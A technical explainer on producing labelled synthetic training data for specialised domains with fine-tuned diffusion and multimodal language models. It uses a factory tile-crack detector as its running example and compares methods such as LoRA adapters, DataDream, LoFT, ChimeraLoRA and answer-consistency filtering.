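# Generating labelled training data for narrow domains with fine-tuned multimodal models

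## What is being generated, and where does the label come from?

Synthetic training data are examples that a generative model produces for training a second model. The method appeals most in narrow domains, which are specialised fields with their own kind of data and few labelled examples, such as chest X-rays or photographs of factory defects. An engineer typically takes a general model already trained on a very large collection of pictures or text, adapts it to the field with the few real examples available, and uses it to produce many more.

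Suppose a factory photographs each tile it makes as it comes off the line, and wants a program that detects cracks. It has thousands of photographs of intact tiles but only 50 of cracked ones, because a well-run line produces few cracks. A public dataset of magnetic tiles (parts for electric motors), which *Joint Attention-Guided Feature Fusion Network for Saliency Detection of Surface Defects* (2024) uses as a test, is also unbalanced, with 952 images of defect-free tiles and 57 of cracked ones.

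A labelled example is an input together with the answer a model should return for it. In the factory, the input is a photograph and the label is a word, "cracked" or "intact". Some labels are more detailed, such as a mask that marks every pixel belonging to the crack. Drawing a mask by hand takes much longer than choosing a word.

A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers it uses to turn input into output, until it gives high probabilities to the correct labels for the labelled examples. If it has only 50 cracks to train on, it may learn to detect an incidental feature that the photographs share, such as a shadow from the same lamp.

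The generator produces the synthetic examples, and the student model trains on them. In the factory example, the student model is the crack detector. A generator trained on far more images than the factory owns may be able to supply cracks that the 50 photographs lack.

### How the generators produce their output

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training minimises

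$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the weights. In words, training raises the probability of whichever token really came next. A prompt is just the beginning of the sequence. If it asks for an inspector's note about a cracked tile, the model continues with a probable note, and a second run gives a different one because the draws are random.

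A multimodal language model takes in images as well as text. An encoder turns the image into a series of tokens that the model processes along with the words, so the model can take a photograph of a tile and output "hairline crack, lower left corner". Some of these models also generate images. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) describes models with one shared vocabulary for image and text tokens, which generate images by the next-token procedure above. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) classes designs that write text token by token and generate images by diffusion as hybrids. Commercial models can be harder to classify. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in the language model itself, and heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* reports the company's statement that it is autoregressive, meaning that it generates images token by token.

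A diffusion model turns random noise into an image. During training, a program adds a known amount of noise to a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image $x_t$, the step number $t$ and a condition $c$, usually a text prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of a series of steps until a picture remains. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. Newer models such as FLUX.1 Fill, which *REDiff-AD* (Tsai, Chang and Ding, 2026) uses to add defects to product photographs, learn a nearly straight path from noise to image and so need fewer steps. An ordinary diffusion model returns only pixels, so the label has to come from another source.

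### Fine-tuning and LoRA

General image generators have trained on few close-ups of tile glaze. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, specific set of data, here the 50 photographs. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new domain needs its own copy of the whole model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of one such copy as 350 gigabytes for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

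Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A neural network consists largely of matrices that multiply their input. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ by

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. Training changes $A$ and $B$ only. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original left off, and in practice a constant scales the product $BA$.

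*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adapted with LoRA at rank 8. Full fine-tuning would train $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216$ numbers, while LoRA trains $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$, which is 256 times fewer. At rank 64, LoRA trains 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the full matrix. However, $BA$ can shift the output only within a space of $r$ dimensions out of 4,096, whatever the input.

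On small datasets, LoRA seems to perform about as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared the two methods on language models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets and fell behind once the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Those experiments did not cover image generators, but a set of 50 photographs is unlikely to exceed an adapter's capacity, so the number of photographs is the tighter limit.

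### The distribution that the examples should come from

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The real distribution $p(x, y)$ is the joint probability of inputs and labels in the place where the student model will work. For the factory, that means this camera, this kiln and this glaze. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

$$p(x, y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

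An invented set of 10,000 tiles illustrates the two readings. In this set, 100 tiles have a crack, and 20 of those cracks appear as a thin dark line in a corner. Another 30 tiles have a similar corner line that is only a scratch in the glaze. If we start from the label, $p(\text{crack}) = 0.01$ and $p(\text{corner line} \mid \text{crack}) = 0.2$, so the probability that a tile has both a crack and a corner line is 0.002. If we start from the photograph, 50 tiles show a corner line, so $p(\text{corner line}) = 0.005$, and 20 of those 50 are cracked, so $p(\text{crack} \mid \text{corner line}) = 0.4$. The product is again 0.002.

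Each split has one factor that a person or the real world can supply and one that a model can supply. We can therefore make a labelled example by choosing $y$ and generating $x$, or by taking a real $x$ and generating $y$. The remaining option is to have a model generate both.

### Choosing the label and generating the input

In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) generated images of cracked magnetic tiles. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for the diffusion model FLUX.2 on 20 to 50 real images of cracks, all with the same short caption, and sampled about 1,000 new images. They added all of these to the training set without filtering. Each was labelled a crack because the adapter had trained only on cracks.

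The factor that the generator can get wrong is $p(x \mid y)$. It may return an intact tile when asked for a crack, or cracks of a kind that the kiln never produces. Its cracks may also be too narrow a selection. If the factory's staff mostly photographed dramatic cracks, so that 2 of the 50 pictures show a corner line when 10 should, the generator will probably make corner lines too rare as well. A less obvious problem arises in designs like that of Dushenev and colleagues, where the generator supplies only cracks and every intact tile is real. Any trace that the generator leaves in the pixels then indicates the label, and the student model can learn to detect the trace instead of the crack.

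People can check whether generated images match their labels. In *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave a multimodal language model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, two reference photographs of insulators with the same type of damage and asked for a new image that combined them. The new image took its label from the references, and a person then accepted it or had the model generate another. This check was needed because generic prompts often produced images that mixed two types of damage or lacked the feature that defines the type.

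The factory also sets $p(y)$, and for a yes-or-no label a wrong setting does limited harm. Suppose half the training photographs show cracks, but only one in a hundred does on the production line. If $p(x \mid y)$ is right, a well-trained student model overstates the odds of a crack by a factor of 99 for every photograph, so the factory can correct the odds by dividing them by 99. Masks are harder, because someone has to decide which crack shapes to include. For electron-microscope images of radiation damage, *Improving Combined Detection and Classification of TEM Defects* (2026) measured the shape, size, orientation and number of defects in real images, used those statistics to create new masks, and had a diffusion model generate an image to fit each mask. However, according to *OSAGEN* (2026), a generator that must follow a mask strictly may copy its outline mechanically, produce a weak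 or partial defect, or produce no defect at all. If it produces none, an intact surface enters the training set with a crack marked on it.

The same approach works for text. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) specify the urgency of a patient's case in the prompt and have a language model write a matching message. They classify this as generating text and label jointly, but it fits better here because the urgency label comes from the prompt.

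### Taking a real input and generating the label

The factory's camera has probably stored many unsorted photographs, and a multimodal language model can label each one "cracked" or "intact". The photographs are real, so $p(x)$ is right as long as they come from the line where the detector will work, but $p(y \mid x)$ may be wrong. A labeller that calls every thin corner line a crack puts 1 where the true value is 0.4, and labels 30 scratched tiles as cracked.

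Several labellers can vote on each label. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports a project in which three language models labelled texts for media bias by majority vote, producing 48,330 labels without human annotators. Voting removes errors that the models make separately, but not errors that all three share.

When a model labels real photographs, only the label is synthetic, so it makes sense to distinguish this route from generative augmentation, which creates new inputs. *Leveraging Image Generators to Address Data Scarcity* (2026), a study of forest mapping from drones, used a classifier to label 25,106 real, unlabelled photographs and treated them as a separate source from the generated images to test whether the benefits of the two add up. The distinction matters for the factory because its ten thousand stored photographs contain about 100 cracks, and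 even a perfectly accurate labeller cannot find more than that.

### Generating both

A common version uses one model to make the image and another to label it. *SynSur* (2026) adapts the diffusion model FLUX.1 to factory surfaces with LoRA, uses it to paint a defect inside a chosen region, and then runs a segmentation model on the result to outline the defect. The final mask is therefore based on the defect that appeared rather than the one requested, which avoids the failure that *OSAGEN* describes. But $p(x)$ can now be wrong because the image is synthetic, and $p(y \mid x)$ because the label is. Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, point out that the labeller's skill limits every later step.

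One model can also generate an image and its mask together. *JoDiffusion* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compresses the mask into the same kind of representation that the diffusion model uses for images, then removes noise from both together. Each influences the other at every step, which is meant to keep them in agreement. Errors remain around small objects and edges, and the method repairs them by giving any very small region the most common label on its boundary. That is reasonable for the everyday scenes in the paper's tests, but it could erase a hairline crack, which is itself a very small region. Even when the image and mask match perfectly, they can show a crack that no tile in the factory would have.

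Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, generated images and labels together for Philips electric shavers, starting from 50 real photographs of three kinds of printing defect. They fine-tuned a diffusion model separately for each kind. One branch of the model renders the whole shaver part while a linked branch renders only the defect, and a segmentation network turns the defect image into a mask. They generated 500 image-mask pairs per kind of defect. Only the mask comes from joint generation, because the choice of fine-tuned model already determines the type of defect.

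Multimodal language models that write image and text tokens into one sequence need no second branch. The model in effect samples from $p(y)$ and then $p(x \mid y)$ if the text comes first, or from $p(x)$ and then $p(y \mid x)$ if the image comes first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists both image and text as output, so a single request could return a tile and a description of its crack. Both factors would then depend on one model, and errors in one may well be correlated with errors in the other.

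Tsai and colleagues combine these routes. They start from a photograph of an intact product, which factories have in abundance, and copy onto it the look of a defect from one reference photograph, without fine-tuning. The defect type comes from the reference. To make the mask, they use the network's internals to find which parts of the new image drew most on the reference, then refine that rough area using edges and colours in the finished picture.

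### Flips, crops and graphics engines

Engineers enlarged small datasets long before they had such generators. Conventional augmentation flips, rotates, crops or recolours existing photographs and keeps their labels. Four rotations and a mirror image turn 50 photographs of square tiles into 400, which teaches the student model that orientation does not matter, but all 400 show the same 50 cracks. Wang and Wang use a generator because geometric changes cannot produce a new defect pattern. The inherited label is usually still correct, but Sapkota, Raza and colleagues (2025) note in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* that cropping can remove vital details. For example, a crop that cuts off the crack leaves an intact tile labelled "cracked".

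Simulation builds the scene in a graphics engine such as Blender or Unreal. An artist models the tile and the crack in three dimensions, and the mask is exact because the scene file specifies where the crack is. The weakness is in $p(x \mid y)$, because rendered glaze under rendered light tends to look unlike the factory's photographs. Trabucco and colleagues add that making a handful of images this way can take several weeks, compared with minutes for a diffusion model. A generator trained on real photographs can come closer to their appearance, but someone then has to establish where the crack is.

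## How is an image generator adapted to a narrow domain?

An image generator can be adapted to a narrow domain by fine-tuning it on a few real photographs before generating any training data. *DataDream* (Kim, Bader and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach because class names can mislead a general generator. For the class "clothes iron" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an earlier method that worked from class names and descriptions produced mostly pictures of the metal. Kim, Bader and colleagues believe they were the first to fine-tune a generator this way to make training data. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, dates from 2022, but later designs still follow the same steps and mostly change how they divide the real images among LoRA adapters.

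### The recipe

The factory with 50 photographs of cracks would first choose which of them to use. The number of labelled examples per class is counted in "shots", and DataDream's main tests use 16, drawn at random. With very few shots, the choice of photographs strongly affects the output. For the Spitfire, one class in a set of aircraft photographs, the first photograph was black and white, and an adapter trained on it alone produced only black-and-white planes. Training on four photographs added colour, but only the narrow palette of those four. Every picture in that set also has a black border along the bottom, which the generator reproduced after training on a single example. A shadow from the factory's lamp would appear in the synthetic tiles in the same way, so it is worth picking photographs by hand that differ in lighting, glaze and kind of crack.

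Each photograph needs a caption, because a text-to-image model trains on pairs of images and text. DataDream uses the same caption for a whole class, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, much as Dushenev and colleagues did for their cracked tiles. A shared caption is easy to write, but the model learns to associate the class name with everything the photographs have in common, including a lamp shadow. A captioning model can instead describe each picture, including its background, so that a later prompt can change the background.

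Then comes the fine-tuning, which trains only the LoRA matrices on the usual task of predicting the added noise:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta,A,B}(x_t, t, c)\,\big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is that noise and the condition $c$ is the caption. (Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image.) DataDream puts rank-16 adapters in the attention layers, where parts of the image draw on one another and on the prompt, and also in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. It goes through the photographs 200 times in batches of eight, which for 16 photographs makes 400 updates.

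DataDream departs from normal practice by fine-tuning the generator without a penalty that preserves its other abilities. Those abilities matter little when the generator will only produce training data for one field. DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a particular object such as someone's dog, includes the penalty. When Kim and colleagues added it to DataDream, the accuracy of a student model trained only on the synthetic aircraft images fell from 71.1% to 18.6%.

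DataDream reuses the training caption as the prompt and generates 500 images per class, each from different noise. It labels each image with the class name in the prompt and does not filter out bad images.

The student is CLIP, a model that has learned from captioned pictures to match images with text, and can therefore classify a photograph by comparing it with each class name. It already scores 64.1% on average over ten datasets before any further training. Kim and colleagues fine-tune it, again with LoRA, on the real and synthetic images together, using the loss

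$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{synthetic}},$$

in which each term is an average over its own images. With 16 real and 500 synthetic images per class, one real photograph counts as much as 125 synthetic ones ($0.8/16$ against $0.2/500$). The synthetic images are numerous, but the real ones still dominate the training.

### Guidance: how closely to follow the prompt

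Sampling has a setting that matters a good deal for training data. Image generators normally use classifier-free guidance, which steers the picture towards the prompt without a separate classifier to do the steering. It depends on a trick during training, when the program occasionally leaves out the prompt. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Salient Concept-Aware Generative Data Augmentation*, for instance, give each of their generator's inputs a 5% chance of being absent. One network thus learns to predict the noise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step it makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

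$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w = 1$ the unprompted prediction cancels out, so the sampler uses only the prompted one. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to the prediction.

The cost is variety. Roughly speaking, guidance draws images from a distorted distribution,

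$$\tilde p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{w},$$

although the relation is not exact for the finished image. Take the 10,000 invented tiles again. Of the 50 with a thin corner line, 40% had a crack. Suppose another 50 tiles show an obvious fissure and 80% of those are cracked. At $w = 1$, a request for a crack returns two fissures for every corner line, which is the correct proportion. At $w = 2$ the ratio is 4 to 1, and at $w = 7.5$ it is about 180 to 1. A student trained on the last set would hardly ever see the faint cracks, which are the ones it most needs help with.

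With low guidance, more of the images miss the class altogether. But *LoFT* (Kim, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that lowering guidance increases the variety of images made from class names alone and improves the students trained on them. *LoFT* sets $w$ to 2, as DataDream does, which seems sensible because a fine-tuned generator needs less guidance to stay on the subject.

### One adapter per class, per image, or in between

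DataDream comes in two versions, one with an adapter for each class and one with a single adapter for the whole dataset. Sharing an adapter helps when the classes look alike. On the aircraft, student models trained only on synthetic images reached 71.2% with the shared adapter and 60.3% with separate ones. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land, separate adapters did better, reaching 85.4% against 80.3% for the shared one. A shared adapter can also give a class features that belong to other classes. It tended to draw Volkswagen Beetles in the white, grey and red of the other cars, while the Beetle's own adapter produced yellow and orange ones. A factory with cracks, chips and bubbles on the same glaze would probably gain from a shared adapter, though it might blur the differences between the defects.

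Either way, DataDream trains on all of a class's photographs together, and so assumes that they have enough in common to sum up. LoFT starts from the objection that this averages away details visible in only one photograph, such as the back of a car. It trains a separate adapter for every image, at rank 2, and lets each one overfit on purpose. To generate, it picks two images of the same class at random and adds half of each adapter:

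$$W' = W + \tfrac{1}{2}B_iA_i + \tfrac{1}{2}B_jA_j.$$

Sixteen photographs make 120 pairs, and each pair can produce many pictures from different noise. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on 500 generated images for each ImageNet class. It reached 45.4% with fused pairs of adapters but only 30.9% with single adapters, whose output is close to a copy of one photograph. When they mixed three adapters equally, the classifier reached 44.1% and they saw more visual flaws in the images.

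This design needs every photograph to be a good example. One mislabelled image out of 16 appears in 15 of the 120 pairs, so it affects one in eight synthetic images. The synthetic images also stay between the real ones, so the real set has to contain the extremes. If none of the factory's photographs shows a crack running into a corner, fusing two of them is unlikely to produce one.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *ChimeraLoRA*, a different team despite the shared surname, look for a middle way with only four shots. In their comparisons, LoFT's single-image adapters gave near-duplicates, while DataDream's class adapter gave more varied pictures that sometimes lacked the object. ChimeraLoRA shares the matrix $A$ among all the images of a class and gives each image a matrix $B_i$ of its own, called a head:

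$$W' = W + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i B_i\Big)A, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

$A$ acts on the layer's input and is meant to hold what the class has in common. The $B_i$ turn the result into output and hold the details of each photograph. For every new picture the program draws fresh weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative numbers that add up to one. With four images the average weight is always 0.25, and the parameter $\alpha$ controls the spread. The standard deviation is 0.32 at $\alpha = 0.2$, where one photograph often dominates, and 0.09 at $\alpha = 5$, where all four contribute almost equally. The usual setting is $\alpha = 1$, which makes every mixture equally likely. Fresh weights for each picture gave a student accuracy of 61.5%, against 59.4% for fixed equal weights, but generation took about a third longer.

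On some data, changing how training images are cropped helped as much as the shared matrix. Random crops can cut off the object, so ChimeraLoRA uses an object detector to find whatever the caption names and keeps it whole in every crop. On the aircraft, this change alone raised LoFT from 41.7% to 44.4%, the shared matrix alone raised it to 43.9%, and the two together raised it to 46.0%. But the detector has to recognise the object, so Kim and colleagues suggest a specialised tool for medical images, and a hairline crack would probably need one too.

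### What the students gained

All three designs use Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the same CLIP student. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent. A dash marks a combination with no comparable figure.

| Design | Test data | Shots | Generated per class | Real images only | Synthetic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDream | ten datasets | 16 | 500 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| LoFT | ImageNet | 16 | 1,000 | 70.5 | 72.2 | – |
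| LoFT | nine datasets | 16 | 500 | – | 84.7 | 87.2 |
| ChimeraLoRA | nine datasets | 4 | 500 | 71.8 | – | about 74.6 |

DataDream's results varied widely between domains. Synthetic images alone beat the 16 real ones by 12 points for aircraft (71.2% against 59.3%) and by nearly 5 for cars, but lost by 13 points for satellite images and by 9 for textures. Kim and colleagues suspect that the generator was originally trained on few satellite images, and that 16 examples could not make up for this. If they are right, the method is weakest in the fields that most need it, because a general generator will have been trained on few X-rays or images of fired tiles under factory lighting. Adding the real photographs back removed the loss, but on satellite images the student then scored 93.4%, no better than the 93.5% it reached without synthetic data.

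Whether LoFT's synthetic images beat real ones on ImageNet depends on which real-data baseline is used. LoFT's student reached 72.2% with a thousand synthetic images per class. With sixteen real images per class, the student reached 70.5% in LoFT's experiments and 73.4% in DataDream's. DataDream searched over several learning rates for the student and LoFT lists only one, which may explain the gap. For its nine other datasets, LoFT gives no real-only score for a student fine-tuned in the same way. DataDream's real-only scores on those nine average 85.9%. Compared with that average, LoFT's synthetic images look slightly worse on their own and slightly better when combined with real images.

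ChimeraLoRA also has a 16-shot comparison, in which it scores 87.0% and LoFT scores 84.7%. But that LoFT figure comes from a student trained only on synthetic images. With real photographs included, LoFT reports 87.2% on the same nine datasets, and ChimeraLoRA's advantage disappears. The differences between designs at 16 shots are about as large as the differences between two laboratories' ways of training the student, so I would not choose among the designs on this evidence.

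The designs differ more clearly in the four-shot results. Adding DataDream's images to four real ones per class lowered the student's average accuracy from 71.8% to 71.3%, and its accuracy on satellite images from 83.5% to 72.2%. LoFT averaged 72.5%. ChimeraLoRA scored 2.1 points higher than LoFT, or about 74.6%, though on textures and food it too fell short of the student trained only on real images.

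Kim and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the factory case. They gave half the classes in each dataset up to 500 real images and the other half only four, then generated 500 more for each rare class. Across five datasets, accuracy on the rare classes rose by 14.7 points on average. For satellite images, it rose from 13.6% to 51.3%, while accuracy on the common classes fell from 99.2% to 98.0%. For textures, accuracy on the common classes fell further, from 86.5% to 80.2%. Most of the benefit did not depend on ChimeraLoRA's design, since average accuracy over all classes rose by 7.6 points with ChimeraLoRA and 6.5 with DataDream.

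### Starting from a real photograph

The generator can start from a real photograph instead of pure noise. In this approach, called edit-based generation, the program adds noise to the photograph up to some intermediate step, and the model removes it under a prompt. The new image keeps the photograph's label. With little noise, the result is nearly the same photograph, but with a lot of noise it loses the original layout and may change the class.

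Editing real photographs can work from a single image and without fine-tuning, but it assumes that the photographs already contain the variety that matters. Zhao and colleagues object that such edits mostly alter textures, backgrounds and colours. In the factory, the edits would produce the same crack in the same place on a different glaze. DataDream's tests included two edit-based methods, IsSynth and DISEF. At 16 shots, a student trained only on synthetic images reached 74.5% with IsSynth and 72.1% with DISEF, about ten points behind DataDream. Those runs left out the filtering step that both methods normally use to remove failures, which will have lowered their scores. When the student also trained on the real photographs, the gap shrank to about 1.5 points.

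Zhao and colleagues use the real photograph as a reference instead of a starting point. In their example of a ladybird on a leaf, a rival method learned the green along with the insect, then produced green pictures whatever background the prompt specified. To avoid this, they train a separate model that turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers summarising it. The training loss pulls photographs of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, so the embedding should mostly drop the leaf, which does not help to tell one insect from another. The diffusion model, SDXL (a later version of Stable Diffusion), then starts from noise and generates an image using this embedding and a text prompt. A language model writes the prompts, each placing the class in a new setting, and a filter discards the tenth of the images that match the prompt or the reference worst.

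With ten real images and at least 250 synthetic images per class, a CLIP student averaged 85.0% over five datasets, compared with 80.4% for real images alone and 82.3% for Diff-Mix, which combines fine-tuning with edits to real photographs. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the student with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model. They fine-tuned only the parts that process images and framed the task as a multiple-choice question with 26 options. Over six datasets, the model scored 90.09% with their synthetic data and 86.11% with Diff-Mix's.

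Nearly all of that gain comes from two datasets, aircraft (12.4 points) and food (8.3 points). On birds, flowers, cars and dogs, the difference was never more than 1.3 points. With Diff-Mix, fine-tuning lowered the student's score on food from 90.3% to 83.2%. There is no score for a Qwen student fine-tuned on the ten real photographs alone, so the 3.98 points are the difference between two generators and do not measure what synthetic data add.

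The embedding model needs many classes to contrast, and the test datasets have around a hundred or more. It also seems to benefit from classes with many images. On a version of ImageNet where some classes have many images and others very few, accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 39.8% to 69.9%, and the authors think the generator had learned from the common classes which features matter in the rare ones. A factory dataset with only two classes, "cracked" and "intact", offers much less to learn from.

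### Several sensors from one prompt

Aerial and satellite land surveys combine optical images, which clouds can spoil, with infrared images, which can be taken at night, and radar images, which can be taken in any weather. *Contrastive Parameter Disentanglement for Multi-modal Remote Sensing Image Generation* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a generator that produces all three from one prompt, so a single label, such as "river", covers three images.

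They first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter for each sensor and found that the $A$ matrices were similar across sensors but the $B$ matrices were very different. Their design therefore shares one $A$ across all sensors and gives each sensor its own $B$. ChimeraLoRA also shares $A$, but has a $B$ for each photograph. They start training by fine-tuning the whole image network on optical images. They then freeze the network and train $A$ to give similar outputs for the same kind of scene, whichever sensor recorded it, and different outputs for different scenes. Finally, they freeze $A$ and train each $B$ to predict noise in its own sensor's images.

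The adapter works only within the strongest directions of each original weight matrix. To decide how many to keep, Zhang and colleagues split the matrix into independent directions, take each one's share $P_k$ of the total squared strength, and compute

$$r = \Big\lceil \exp\Big(-\sum_k P_k \log P_k\Big) \Big\rceil.$$

The value of $r$ is 100 for a matrix with 100 equally strong directions and small for one dominated by a few. Using the full matrix instead produced worse images for all three sensors.

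Three separate runs from random noise would put the river in three different places. To prevent this, the program imposes the optical image's self-attention map on the infrared and radar images at every step. The map records how strongly each part of the optical image draws on every other part. The method assumes that the optical image is a good guide to the layout of the other two.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on synthetic images alone, in sets one, two and three times the size of the original, and tested them on real images. Averaged over the three sizes, a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 83.9% on optical images and 62.3% on radar when trained on their generator's images, against 79.9% and 51.7% for the best rival generators. The lead was less consistent with VGG19, an older classifier, which scored 50.7% on the largest radar set, against 58.0% with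 images from a rival generator called DiffusionSat. The comparison includes no classifier trained on real images, so it cannot show whether the synthetic images are a good substitute for them. Real images were also not scarce, since the larger of the two datasets supplied 5,600 training images per sensor, over a hundred times the number the factory has of its cracks.

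## How is a multimodal language model adapted to write labelled examples?

A multimodal language model usually writes the text of a labelled example, while the image is a real photograph. The label can therefore be richer than a class name, such as a question about the picture and its answer. Engineers adapt the model by fine-tuning it on complete examples of the kind they want it to write. The method was first used with text-only models.

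Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019), in *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on training sentences, each preceded by its label, so that it could write a new sentence for a given label. Their method, LAMBADA, generates ten times as many sentences as it needs and keeps those that a classifier, trained on the same few real examples, most confidently assigns to the intended label. With five real sentences per class from a set of flight enquiries, a student model built on BERT, another early language model, reached 75.7% accuracy, against 53.3% without synthetic sentences. The 53.3% model was also the classifier used for filtering, so even an inaccurate filter was useful. On customer-support questions the gain was much smaller, from 67.2% to 68.6%. The flight data were badly unbalanced, and the team thinks the extra sentences for rare classes explain the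 difference.

*Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation* (Nayak, Nan et al., 2024) trains a model, Bonito, to write the question as well as the answer. Bonito takes a passage and a type of task, such as a yes-no question, and writes a question about the passage with its answer. Nayak, Nan and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 1.65 million examples of this form, which they built from 38 existing datasets. Bonito then wrote tasks from unlabelled documents, including medical research and contracts. Student models that could already follow instructions gained 22.1 points on average in F1, a score out of 100 that balances wrong answers against missed ones, after training on these tasks. Training the same models on the raw documents instead lowered their scores by 0.8 points. Much of the gain seems to come from learning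 the form of the task, because two student models that had already been trained on the same task types with general data gained only 0.0 and 0.9 points. Bonito's answers were also imperfect. GPT-4o gave the same answer to 71% to 76% of its questions, and on medical passages it sometimes replied "unanswerable" where Bonito had written yes or no.

### Training the generator on tasks from other fields

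In *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), Cheng, Huang and colleagues extended this approach to images from biomedicine, food and remote sensing (pictures of the ground taken from aircraft and satellites). Their generator takes an image and its caption and writes a question with two answers. They call the student models trained on this data AdaMLLM. They used open models, which a hospital or factory can run itself, because sending specialised images to a commercial service raises privacy concerns.

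The generator starts as LLaVA-v1.6, an open multimodal language model with 8 billion parameters. Its fine-tuning data, called seed data, cover 20 image domains and 191 tasks, and come from two public collections. Vision-FLAN supplies images, questions and short answers written by people, with about 1,000 examples per task. ALLaVA adds a caption to each image and a longer answer to each question. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the captions and longer answers, so the method depends partly on a commercial model, although it needs none once the generator is trained.

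The generator learns to write three texts for each image and caption: an instruction, which is a question or request; an informative response, which explains the answer in several steps; and a precise response, which gives the answer in a word or phrase. For a photograph of a tile, the instruction might be "Is this tile damaged?", the informative response might describe a thin dark line running in from the edge, and the precise response might be "cracked". The training loss covers only these three texts. Fine-tuning took 13 hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

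The first version of the generator largely ignored the captions. People had written Vision-FLAN's questions from the images alone, so the captions did little to help predict them. This is a problem in specialised fields, where the caption is the most valuable part of the input. A general model may understand little of a CT scan of an eye socket, for example, while the caption names the bone with the defect. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced 10% of the fine-tuning images with blank ones, so that the model had only the caption to work from in those examples. Human raters' scores for the resulting tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 66.3 to 71.3 for accuracy and from 81.0 to 85.5 for diversity. Before any fine-tuning, LLaVA had scored 63.8 for accuracy and 52.5 for diversity.

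The generator is not fine-tuned again for each new field. It gets its knowledge of the field from the captions, so the field must have captioned images. Cheng and colleagues had about 470,000 captioned images from biomedical papers, 130,000 photographs with recipes, and 40,000 captioned aerial and satellite images. These fields had many captions but few questions. The factory could use the method only if inspectors had written notes about its photographs of cracks.

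### Keeping only the answers that agree

A generator without expert knowledge writes many wrong answers, and experts are expensive as checkers. Cheng and colleagues instead compare the generator's two answers. A text-only language model, Llama-3-8B, reads the question and both answers and classes them as consistent, inconsistent or open (for requests with no single right answer). They keep only the consistent ones, about 30% of the total. At that rate, the factory's 50 cracks would yield about 15 questions.

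As with labellers that vote, agreement helps only against mistakes that the two answers make separately. For a yes-no question, if one response is right with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, independently, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}.$$

With $a = b = 0.7$, the result is 0.84. If the two responses always make the same mistakes, it stays at 0.7. The generator's responses are not independent, because one model writes both, and it writes the informative response after the precise one. The filter still helped. For biomedicine, raters scored the unfiltered precise responses at 64.3, the unfiltered informative responses at 61.0, and the filtered answers at 75.1. For food, the scores rose from 77.2 and 75.5 to 84.3.

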